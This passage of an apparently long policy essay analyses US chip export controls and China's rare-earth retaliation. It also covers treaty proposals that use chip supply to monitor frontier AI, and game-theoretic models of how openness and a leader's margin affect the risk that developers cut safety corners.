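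There is stronger evidence that the controls have limited large-scale deployment. A developer can make a training run more efficient, but serving more people takes more chips, and China has between a twentieth and a tenth of the world's supply. Moonshot's paused subscriptions are consistent with a chip shortage. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* finds that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, which is also consistent with a shortage, although low prices and free models hold down Chinese revenue too. The controls would have limited deployment more if the United States had restricted the H20 from the start, since that chip was well suited to running models.

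The United States has an enormous lead over China in compute, and Huawei's memory shortage will probably keep it that large until at least 2028. The American lead in models is a matter of months, and the controls deserve only part of the credit for it, because the United States was already ahead when they began, with more investment and a larger cloud industry. The compute lead will become more valuable if AI systems do a growing share of the research on their successors, because a laboratory can then turn chips directly into faster progress. If better methods keep closing the gap in models as they did in 2025 and 2026, the compute lead will mostly determine who can serve more customers.

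## Retaliation, bargaining and agreements

China depends on foreign chips, but it refines metals that American and European manufacturers need. Since 2023 Beijing has built a licensing system for those metals that resembles the American system for chips. It announced most of the important steps within days of a new restriction or tariff from the United States or an ally.

### From gallium to rare earths

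On 3 July 2023, three days after the Dutch government published its licence requirement for lithography machines, China's Ministry of Commerce announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences from 1 August. Gallium is used in radar and power electronics, and germanium in optical fibre and infrared lenses. Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal that August, because applicants were still waiting for approval. China later required licences for some graphite and antimony products.

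The ministry replaced licensing with a ban for American buyers on 3 December 2024, the day after the United States announced its restrictions on high-bandwidth memory. Under the ban, China in principle refuses to export gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and examines graphite buyers more strictly, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Another clause bars all dual-use exports to American military users. The ministry also threatened to punish anyone in a third country who passed the materials on to American buyers. American imports of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico rose steeply over the next few months, so some people evidently did so anyway.

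Rare earths are 17 metals, several of which go into the strong magnets in electric motors, wind turbines and missiles. In April 2025, two days after President Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country, China began requiring licences for seven of them, including dysprosium and terbium. The resulting shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*). Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week that May because it lacked magnets.

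On 9 October 2025, China added five more rare earths and some processing technology and equipment to its export controls, ten days after the United States extended its Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones. China's new rules also covered foreign-made goods. A company outside China would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if controlled Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value, or if the producer had used Chinese rare-earth technology. These provisions closely follow the American de minimis and foreign direct product rules, although the usual American limit for goods going to China is 25 per cent. Chinese officials would decide licence applications case by case for material used to make logic chips at 14 nanometres or finer. If the rules had taken full effect that December as planned, a Dutch toolmaker might have needed permission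 from both the United States and China for the same shipment.

China gained the legal powers to use its position fairly recently, through an export control law in 2020 and detailed dual-use regulations in 2024. Nobody knows how well China could enforce the foreign-goods rule abroad, because it suspended the rule before the main provisions took effect.

### The truce

Trump and Xi Jinping met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. According to Ganglani, Trump agreed to lower tariffs, and Xi agreed to act against fentanyl ingredients, resume soybean purchases and pause rare-earth controls. The United States suspended its new ownership rule for a year, and China did the same with its October measures and its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony.

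Each side mostly withdrew measures it had taken recently. The April licensing requirements for seven elements, which had caused most of the trouble for manufacturers, stayed in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). So did the ban on exports to American military users (Global Times, *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals*, 2026). The White House said at the time that China would issue general licences to suppliers of American customers, which would have lifted the April controls in practice. A year later, rare-earth shipments were still far below their earlier level, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026).

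The truce has survived through short extensions. Trump and Xi extended it to 10 January 2027 at their Washington meeting in September 2026, and on 9 November the Chinese ministry extended its rare-earth suspension to the same date (AsiaOne, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). The suspension of the metals ban now runs to 27 January. The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule on rented chips took effect. China's published summary mentioned neither rare earths nor chips. Observers expected any further extension to wait for the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December.

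Beijing seems comfortable with this arrangement. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told Reuters that China had learned to keep its promises step by step instead of all at once. That leaves it something to withhold if Washington toughens its position, which may happen soon. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the Chinese embassy warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains when the Senate moved in July to add the three chip bills to the annual defence bill.

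### Minerals and chips compared

In January 2026 the political economist Alvin Camba argued in *The Burn and the Choke* that if the United States and China had both pushed their controls to the limit, American leverage over chips would have outlasted Chinese leverage over rare earths.

Cutting off minerals does damage sooner than cutting off chips. A car plant that runs out of magnets has to stop, and in 2025 some plants came close to stopping within about two months. A data centre that can't buy new chips keeps running on its old ones, so the developer that owns it is affected later, when its next model is smaller or late. Stockpiles can delay the effect further, as Huawei's stockpile of memory did. Buyers of minerals can also stockpile. According to Camba, the carmakers Hyundai and Kia hold about a year's supply of rare earths and magnets. The American defence stockpile would keep selected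 weapons production going for several months.

Minerals are also easier to replace, at least in principle. Akimitsu compared where minerals lie in the ground with where companies mine and refine them. For every mineral with reported reserves, the reserves were the least geographically concentrated and refining was the most. Gallium has no reported reserves because it occurs in small amounts in ordinary aluminium ore. China's position therefore comes from the plants it has built, which other countries could also build. Western chemists developed the main separation methods decades ago, and Camba lists projects in Canada, Australia, Norway and Japan that could substantially weaken China's position by the early 2030s if they reach their planned capacity.

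The finding about refineries doesn't settle the matter by itself, because ASML's monopoly doesn't depend on a natural deposit either. People built both chokepoints, but the two differ in how hard they are to copy. A rare-earth refinery is a chemical plant whose main problems are cost, pollution and cheap Chinese competition. A chain of specialised suppliers spent decades developing the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, and no one outside that chain has yet made a commercial one.

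Japan's experience suggests that even refineries take longer to build than optimists expect. Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan stopped during a dispute in 2010, and prices then rose roughly tenfold by some estimates. The Japanese government paid for mines and processing abroad, yet a decade later Japan still bought around 60 per cent of its rare earths from China, down from about 90. Heavy rare earths such as dysprosium and terbium are even harder to source elsewhere, because separating them is complex and the market is too small to attract many investors. Camba acknowledges these difficulties. China presumably meant its October 2025 controls on processing equipment to add to them, much as American controls on chipmaking tools slow Huawei's suppliers.

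Camba's argument is weaker when it treats American controls as more precise than Chinese ones. American rules can single out chips above a certain speed, whereas a rare-earth ban, Camba argues, also raises prices for China's own magnet makers because traders hoard. But an export ban ordinarily leaves more of a material at home, which should lower domestic prices once the hoarding stops. Licensing is also quite precise, since Chinese officials can approve magnets for a washing-machine maker and refuse them to an arms company, and applicants must disclose their customers. And because the American limits were precise, Nvidia could design the H800 and the H20 to stay within them.

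Camba argues persuasively that control over chips lasts longer than control over dysprosium. Chips improve so fast that a country without the newest ones keeps falling behind, whereas dysprosium never becomes obsolete and a country can end its dependence by building a refinery. He also argues that Chinese purchases of permitted chips fund the next American generation and keep China dependent. This works only if China keeps buying, and so far few H200s have reached Chinese customers. Camba relied on an estimate that smuggled chips made up 6 to 10 per cent of China's AI computing capacity, but Epoch AI has since put the share at about a third.

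The chip chokepoint will probably last longer than China's hold on rare earths, mainly because lithography is so hard to copy. But governments bargain under short deadlines, and an advantage that will still exist in 2032 is little help to a president whose car plants are about to close. China's rare earth controls do damage faster, and Camba concedes that they won a pause in an American export control in October 2025. They should become less effective as new refineries open, which gives Beijing a reason to use them before then.

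### Trading chip access for concessions

For years American officials refused to discuss the chip controls in trade talks. In August 2023 Chinese officials asked Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, to relax them, and she replied that the United States did not negotiate over national security. In July 2025 her successor, Howard Lutnick, said that renewed H20 sales were part of a deal for magnets, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the H20 a "negotiating chip".

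People who regard the controls as a security measure object to trading them away, because a chip is just as useful to a Chinese weapons laboratory whatever Washington received in exchange. They also worry that if Washington gives up one control under pressure, Beijing will have a reason to apply pressure whenever a new one appears. The Dutch government has accepted lost sales for ASML partly because Washington described China's progress in chips as a common danger. Those losses will be harder to defend at home if Washington trades its own controls for soybean orders. Companies will also put less effort into complying with a rule that may be dropped at the next summit.

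The opposing argument is that chip controls should be negotiable, because a target makes concessions only if it expects relief in return. A government that denies access whatever the target does, as CoCom's embargo did, gets no concessions. Leverage over chips will also lose value as Huawei improves, so a government that never trades it may end up with neither the leverage nor the concession. Washington also needed something to offer China when magnets ran short in 2025.

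Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) criticises both approaches for treating chips as a prize. It argues that smuggling and more efficient algorithms have already undermined the idea of a permanent chokepoint, and that Washington's policy changes make it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan. It proposes adding limits on large training runs and checks on who uses frontier models through the cloud. The complaint about inconsistency is well founded, but temporary leverage can still be worth trading, and China is currently short of chips.

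China can reverse its concessions more easily than the United States can. It can stop issuing magnet licences in a day, but the United States can't recall chips it has delivered, although they lose much of their value within a few years. A careful American negotiator would therefore ask for China's part of the deal first, or sell in small batches. China also has to want the chips on offer, and Chinese companies have shown little interest in the H200. American security officials least want to sell the goods that would probably win large concessions, such as Blackwell chips and advanced lithography machines.

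The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a negotiator can gain by giving up the freedom to concede. The AI Overwatch Act would take that freedom from the president by blocking sales of Blackwell-class chips for at least 18 months. China would then gain little by threatening the president over those chips, but the president could not offer them even as part of a very valuable deal.

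The record so far supports keeping the controls out of trade deals. The United States suspended one of its own controls and resumed H20 sales, but it still receives fewer rare earths than before the dispute. How much that matters depends on what one expects Chinese AI to do. If delaying Chinese developers by a year prevents serious military harm, hardly any trade concession could justify giving up that delay, but even a modest concession could if the main effect is that Nvidia loses some customers.

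### Chip supply as a means of enforcement

Some researchers suggest using the concentrated chip supply to monitor AI development and enforce safety limits on everyone, including the countries that control the supply. In 2024, Belfield proposed one such plan, the Secure Chips Agreement. It is modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, whose members may export nuclear material to a non-nuclear state only if the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies its safeguards there. Under the agreement, a new International AI Agency would set safety and security standards for frontier training and check whether countries met them. Participants would sell large quantities of the best AI chips only to countries that passed.

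Belfield would build the system in stages. Each advanced chip would get a unique identity, and a registry would record every transfer, at first using reports from only six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta). Inspectors would then audit suppliers at random, and chips would later need security features such as location checks and limits on how many chips can work together. Members would withhold chips from countries outside the agreement only after these steps.

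The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea could run the scheme together, since they control the key steps in chip production. Other countries would join so they could keep buying chips. Belfield argues that they couldn't stockpile chips and leave, because new generations soon make old ones uncompetitive. Governments with strict rules at home would also have a reason to deny chips to a "compute haven", a country that attracted developers by having no rules.

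The proposal has some of the nuclear treaty's faults. Countries such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent a club of producers that decides who may have advanced technology. The scheme would also reward smuggling, more efficient training and domestic chip production. Belfield thought these problems manageable because the chip controls already create the same incentives and diversion was then small, but by the end of 2025 it no longer was. China is the hardest case. Belfield thought an agency of American allies without China was more likely than one that included it, but said the agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access, which the present controls don't. That offer means little unless Washington would sell China its best chips after a successful inspection.

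Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty led jointly by the United States and China in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers think that AI far more capable than people would probably cause human extinction if built with current methods. The draft treaty would halt progress towards such systems, possibly for decades, but let people keep using existing ones. An executive council, initially made up of only the two countries, would act by consensus, and either country could veto decisions by the technical body that carried out inspections.

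The main limits apply to the total number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴, would be over the line. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The two limits work together. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second at their rated 16-bit speed, so a secret run of 10²⁴ would take

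10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds, or two years

At a third of the rated speed, which is more realistic, it would take six. A run of 10²² operations would take only about three weeks, so the rules could not reliably catch small violations.

Better algorithms would make these limits less protective. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed for a given ability fall by a factor of three each year. To keep the same margin of safety, inspectors would have to lower the 16-chip limit to about one chip within two and a half years. The draft therefore also bans research that makes general-purpose AI more capable. Compliance would be checked through interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that the treaty would give up the American lead, forgo useful technology and create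 powers that a government could abuse.

### Verification, exit and distrust

Neither proposal works unless inspectors can find the chips. Scher and colleagues insist on locating existing chips as well as tracking new ones, because each side would otherwise assume the other was hiding some. Many chips are already hard to find, because smuggled ones have no proper paperwork and armies won't readily open their data centres to a rival's inspectors. Once inspectors reach the chips, they have to distinguish permitted work from forbidden training without learning trade secrets, and the tools for this are still prototypes.

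Enemies have accepted intrusive inspections before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk for years, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. A few chip factories could be watched similarly. But missiles, unlike chips, earned their owners no money, and a country gained little by keeping a few extra. Inspection systems can also take years to develop. Belfield notes that the IAEA did not adopt its model agreement for comprehensive inspections until the early 1970s, well over a decade after its founding.

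A country might also join and later leave. Under the superintelligence treaty the chips would stay in their data centres, so a government that expelled the inspectors could resume training quickly. Scher and colleagues considered requiring members to dismantle the chips and factories, after which a restart might take a decade, but decided against it so that people could keep the benefits of current AI. Their treaty relies instead on early detection, followed by sanctions and, if necessary, stronger action to disrupt the project. That threat has to be credible even against a nuclear power, and it probably would be credible only if the other members feared superintelligence more than a confrontation. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for the treaty does not exist.

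In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who also works at the Berkeley institute, argues that governments that later want such limits might no longer be able to impose them. Barnett points out that a model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Once a dangerous model exists, inspectors would have to watch much smaller groups of chips, and its owner could not prove that every copy was gone. Chips are also spreading to more countries, and large companies and small groups are publishing methods for training across scattered sites. Estimates of algorithmic progress range from a threefold to a sixtyfold annual reduction in the computing needed, and at the upper end no limit based on chip counts would last long.

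Barnett recommends that governments act early because nobody knows when it will be too late. The proposed measures are to track existing chips, require permanent location checks on new ones, offer small customers cloud access instead of hardware, and keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections. The advice assumes that AI may become dangerous enough to need such limits, though the first two measures would also help enforce ordinary export controls.

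Using chip supply to support a treaty conflicts with using it against a rival. Denying chips to China has given Beijing a reason to build a separate supply chain, which a treaty would also have to cover. That would still be possible, since few Chinese factories can make advanced chips. But American officials would be asking China to admit inspectors to an industry it built to escape American control. China could reasonably suspect that a list of its data centres would help Washington enforce the next embargo.

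Barnett suggests that the two governments start by exchanging information about their large data centres and the abilities of their most advanced systems. Their summits in May and September 2026 produced an agreement to improve communication on AI risks (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), which falls far short of letting each government count the other's chips.

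## How openness changes the race between developers

Export controls and treaties act on AI developers from outside, but developers also change the race themselves when they decide what to publish. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2017) describes most of the ways this could happen. Bostrom used "openness" mainly to mean publishing code, algorithms and scientific findings promptly. At the time, Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu all regularly presented their latest work at conferences.

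### Diffusion and investment

In the short run, publishing a method lets more people use it at little cost. Bostrom expected this effect to be good but small, because so much AI research was already public. Over a longer period, publishing also affects how much companies invest. Economists since Joseph Schumpeter have argued that the prospect of a temporary monopoly encourages firms to innovate, so a company that can't keep its discoveries to itself has less reason to pay for them. Similarly, CSET argues that customers who use a free open-weight model instead of paying for a closed one reduce the revenue that funds new models.

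Companies would still have reasons to invest in research under complete openness. Copying an idea takes time, so its originator keeps a head start. Companies also need to do their own research to understand everyone else's. A firm may own something that becomes more valuable as the idea spreads, as when a software company gives away a program and sells technical support. Talented researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publishing builds their reputations. Openness also saves laboratories the effort of repeating each other's secret work.

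Bostrom concluded that a developer who chooses to be more open probably speeds up progress, since other firms can still profit from their own secrets. A law forcing all developers to be open could speed progress up or slow it down.

In *An open letter to Dario*, addressed to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Gold (2026) proposes slowing AI progress with a law that would require companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. If competitors could sell access to each new model on the day it came out, its developer would struggle to recover the cost of training and would presumably spend less on the next one. But Gold exempts internal models. A company could keep its best model internal and use it for research, so the race might continue where outsiders couldn't see it.

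### The leader's margin

Bostrom considered two long-term problems that very advanced AI would raise. The control problem is how to make such systems do what their designers intend, and the political problem is how to ensure that whoever controls them uses them for the common good.

Openness could affect both by bringing advanced AI sooner. The world would have less time to prepare, and safety research might fall behind because it is already fairly open and has less to gain from further openness. But advanced AI might also arrive in time to prevent another catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic. Bostrom gave these effects little weight because he expected openness to change the speed of progress only modestly.

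He was more worried about the size of the leader's lead. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data separate them, and more of them will be close to the front. Suppose a developer has a working system but needs six more months to build and test the controls. It can do that and still be first if it leads by a year, but if it leads by only a month, it has to choose between finishing the controls and staying ahead. The same problem arises if the controls make the system slower or less capable. And the more developers are near the front, the more likely at least one will go ahead without adequate safeguards.

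In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies describe the same pressure. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing AI development, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. Most of the leading companies keep their weights secret, so the statement also shows that a close race doesn't require openness.

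### Who ends up with power

A closer race makes it less likely that a single developer will control advanced AI. Reducing that risk was one of the stated reasons for founding OpenAI in 2015. Elon Musk, a co-founder, said that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI".

Bostrom thought that who gains from openness would depend on which input was scarce. If computing power is scarce, sharing algorithms favours governments and rich companies, which can buy chips. If one last insight is scarce, sharing favours small groups, because a group that can read everyone else's research needs to add only the missing piece. If research were secret, each group would have to make every discovery itself, which would give large organisations an advantage out of proportion to their size. At today's training costs, computing power looks like the scarcer input, so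 openness about methods probably makes control of chips more important.

Having many independent developers also makes it harder for the world to act together. Bostrom's example is a microorganism that is cheap to engineer and very expensive to defend against. If enough people can make it, someone eventually will, by accident or on purpose. He therefore saw an advantage in a singleton, his term for a world order able to solve its major coordination problems. A singleton could be democratic or despotic. Openness makes a singleton less likely, which he thought might be catastrophic.

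Bostrom was sceptical of the hope that many AI systems would keep one another in check, because systems built from the same published code could share the same flaw and fail together. He added that a balance among the systems would not necessarily protect people, just as competition among early humans did little to protect the other human-like species around them.

### Which kinds of openness help

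Openness to outsiders has safety benefits. Developers can deceive themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its abilities, because a weak system fails visibly while an unsafe one may work well for a long time. Outside experts can correct that bias. They may also care more about the public good than employees do, and so put more effort into safety. Governments can also prepare if they know what developers can do and plan to do.

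Most of these benefits don't require the developer to publish its code, so Bostrom reached a separate verdict on each kind of openness.

| What the developer shares | Main benefit | Main danger | Bostrom's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | More people can use and improve existing methods | A careful leader loses the time to pause | Better early than close to advanced AI |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Governments and the public can prepare | Rivals may race harder | Mixed |
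| Safety methods and risk analysis | Every developer can build more safely | The methods may also reveal how to build stronger systems | Good, if little else leaks out |
| Goals and governance | Rivals have less to fear from losing | Few | Generally good |

Safety methods sometimes improve capabilities. Training models on human judgements of their answers began partly as safety research, and it later helped turn language models into popular products. A company's goals are safer to share than its safety methods, because competitors learn little from the goals about how to build the system.

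Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, suggested that a developer could publish the part of the code that specifies a system's goal and withhold the part that makes the system good at achieving it. The public could then check whether the goal was acceptable. This suits systems whose goals are written as a formula. But a large language model's goals, so far as it has any, come from training and are spread through its weights, where nobody can simply read them.

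According to Bostrom, one of the best reasons for openness is that it reassures others that they will share in the benefits. A developer can't give that assurance if it can stop publishing at any time. This is a problem for developers that plan to be open early and turn secretive later, once the dangers grow. OpenAI made openness part of its name and later kept its most capable models closed.

### Present people and future people

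Whether openness is desirable also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom estimated that almost 1 per cent of the world's population dies each year. Suppose that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would either save everyone then alive or kill them all. If it arrived a year later, almost 1 per cent of people alive today would die before it could save them. If only people alive today count, the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by at least about one percentage point, or somewhat less if the risk is high to begin with. If all future generations count equally, a far smaller reduction would justify the delay, because extinction would prevent all of their lives, while a year's delay would hardly affect them.

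Faster progress is therefore a stronger argument for openness to someone who cares mostly about people alive now. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) took this view for the sake of argument and found that even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Bostrom compared superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström called the position abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom replied in a LessWrong discussion of his paper that he does not claim the position is correct, only that it may be one part of a sensible moral view.

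The value of pausing before deployment weakens the case for openness. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), the best strategy under many of the assumptions Bostrom tried was to reach advanced AI capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. A developer can pause only if nobody is close behind, and publishing its methods would bring competitors closer.

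### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts the argument about the leader's margin into a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

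A team values its own safe victory at 1, a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is enmity. If e = 0, the team doesn't mind who wins safely, and if e = 1, it considers a rival's safe victory no better than a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with a gap of Δ between them. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the follower. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s. The follower therefore stays back as long as

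s − Δ ≤ (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without losing, so it chooses

s = the smaller of 1 and Δ/e

The probability of disaster is 1 − s. This is the same rule that Armstrong and colleagues give for the top team.

When enmity is 1, a gap of 0.6 between leader and follower gives a safety level of 0.6 and a 40 per cent risk of disaster. If published research halves the gap to 0.3, the risk rises to 70 per cent. If the gap is 0.3 but enmity is 0.5, the risk is 40 per cent again, because the follower has less to gain by overtaking. Once the gap is as large as the enmity, the leader can choose complete safety, and a larger lead does not reduce the risk further.

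Different kinds of openness affect different parts of the model. Sharing code reduces the gap between teams, and convincing rivals that they will share in the benefits reduces enmity. The model has no term for sharing safety methods, but one is easy to add. If better methods halve the speed a team loses for each unit of safety, the follower must give up twice as much safety to close the same gap, so the leader can be twice as safe without losing its lead. With enmity 1 and a gap of 0.3, the risk falls from 70 to 40 per cent, even though both teams have the new methods. This supports Bostrom's view that developers should share safety research even with competitors.

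### What developers know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues also asked whether teams are safer when they know more. They assumed that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and a maximum, μ, and compared three situations. The table shows the results of their formulas with enmity 1 and μ = 2.

| What each team knows | Disaster risk, two teams | Disaster risk, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
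| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the two-team case, more knowledge means more risk. A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's can't tell whether cutting corners would help, so it is reluctant to try. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks, but a weak team wins only when its rival is weak too. If both capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever its rival is close, even if both are strong. However, public knowledge can be less risky than private knowledge when enmity and μ are low. When both are 0.5, for example, the risk is 67 per cent if capabilities are public and 78 per cent if each team knows only its own.

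Adding teams raises the risk in every row of this example, and openness tends to bring in more competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a related result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that splitting a fixed amount of industry resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed.

In the original model the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If k is a team's capability minus its safety, team 1 wins with probability

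exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

The number m measures how decisive a small lead is. A developer with a lead of 0.3 in k wins 57 per cent of the time if m is 1 and 86 per cent if m is 6. As m grows without limit, the formula for public capabilities becomes the rule that Armstrong and colleagues found.

Adding luck changes the researchers' conclusion about information. In their main example, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when m, which measures how decisive the race is, is above about 6. Public knowledge is safer in a less decisive race, because cutting corners gains a team little and teams that learn they are far apart compete less. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as private knowledge, but developers who publish benchmark scores are far from completely ignorant.

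Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War history. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of intercontinental missiles without showing them. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States built missiles in a hurry. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information might have prevented that race. But it had the opposite effect in 1957, when the launch of the Sputnik satellite showed the United States that its rival was slightly ahead, and the United States sped up its own delayed programme. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so they don't test it.

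Openness about capabilities, including those of unreleased models, can also help developers hold back from racing each other. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, modelled two firms that continually choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady rate. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. Under some conditions the firms hold back without a government requiring it, because each expects the other to race if it does. But if a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes holding back harder to sustain.

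The two results are compatible. Knowing that a rival is close tempts a developer to cut corners, but developers who have agreed to slow down need to know whether the others are keeping to it. Openness about capabilities is therefore most useful when there is some arrangement to restrain developers, and riskiest when there is none.

### Whether a leader uses its lead for safety

In *Racing to the Precipice*, the leading developer uses all of its spare lead for safety, because a wider winning margin brings it no other benefit. Real developers can use a lead to earn more money, attract investors or get even further ahead. If the lead grows from 0.3 to 0.6 but the leader keeps its safety level at 0.3, the risk stays at 70 per cent. A measure that widens a lead, whether secrecy or a chip control, lowers the risk in this model only if the leader uses the extra lead for safety.

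The effect of widening the gap also depends on how the follower reacts. If a measure doubles the gap from 0.3 to 0.6 but also raises the follower's enmity from 0.5 to 1, the risk stays at 40 per cent. A wider gap can even increase the risk, because a desperate follower may decide that a dangerous system is its only chance. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of states that decide when to use a risky technology, finds that moderately hostile followers wait until they catch up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise this line of work as showing that a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high.

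*The IAEA Solution* proposes using openness to counter this danger. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and in return the follower gives up one kind of technology. Under the right conditions, this deal needs no outside enforcement because each side would lose something by breaking it.

Some leading developers say they would use a lead to work on safety. Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* argues that democracies must lead in AI and should protect their advantage in compute. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, then called for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Together, the two documents describe the strategy the model recommends, which is to stay ahead and use the time for safety. But Amodei also asked governments to require other frontier companies to admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic has committed to do. This suggests that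 even a company that wants to be careful doubts it can rely on its own lead.

Fudenberg and Koh's model shows roughly how dangerous racing would have to be for profit alone to restrain companies. Suppose that two equally matched firms' profits would each grow by 10 per cent a year if both raced and by 5 per cent if both kept pace with safety research. Both would be better off keeping pace only if racing carried a risk of disaster above about 5 per cent a year. Even then, each might race because it expected the other to. The firms in the model care only about their own profits, so harm to anybody else doesn't slow them down.

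There is a little experimental evidence about how people behave when they are ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a race in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward 1 step, while an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised a player's chance of a setback if they won or tied, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

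The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between 60 and 90 per cent. When they explored the data further, they found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so, and less likely when they were ahead. The finding about opponents was solid, but the statistical significance of the finding about being ahead depended on whether the analysis took account of the player's first move. The setbacks also hit only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hit everyone. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that people with a lead become more careful.

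### Where the model is too simple

The race model assumes that the first team to finish gets nearly everything. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) leaves open whether a winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage, but notes that fear of such an advantage could itself drive responsible developers to cut corners. If second place is nearly as good as first, enmity is low and the pressure to cut corners mostly disappears.

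*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) shows that the incentive to race depends heavily on the size of the prize. In its model of two countries, a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W. A country that races has an 85 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. If the countries are evenly matched and a country that raced alone would be certain to win, racing alone is worth 0.85 to it and a joint pause is worth 1 − W/2. Both countries therefore prefer the pause if W is below 0.3, which means that a safe loss is worth more than 70 per cent of a safe win. Self-interest is then enough to stop the race, even though assuming certain victory makes racing as attractive as possible.

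A lead may also be less secure than the model implies. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that a rival could steal the leader's weights, or partial information that would still erase much of the lead. A developer that stays secretive to protect its lead also needs good security, because otherwise it gives up the benefits of openness without protecting the lead.

In the original model, only the winner's precautions matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues also tried a version in which the loser's precautions count, because several developers may test dangerous systems before the race ends. The risk is higher in this version because each team benefits less from its own caution, and the developers who are behind, who tend to be less careful, contribute more of the danger. A wide lead is also less reassuring, since the leader's precautions don't protect anyone from a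 reckless follower.

Finally, safety work doesn't always slow a developer down. Customers want systems that follow instructions and don't leak their data, so some safety work helps a developer compete. The model applies best to precautions that customers don't notice, such as months of testing for rare but catastrophic failures. Nobody can measure enmity or the gap well enough to treat the model's percentages as forecasts. Its most useful lesson is that the effect of publishing depends on enmity and the gap together.

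### The case for openness

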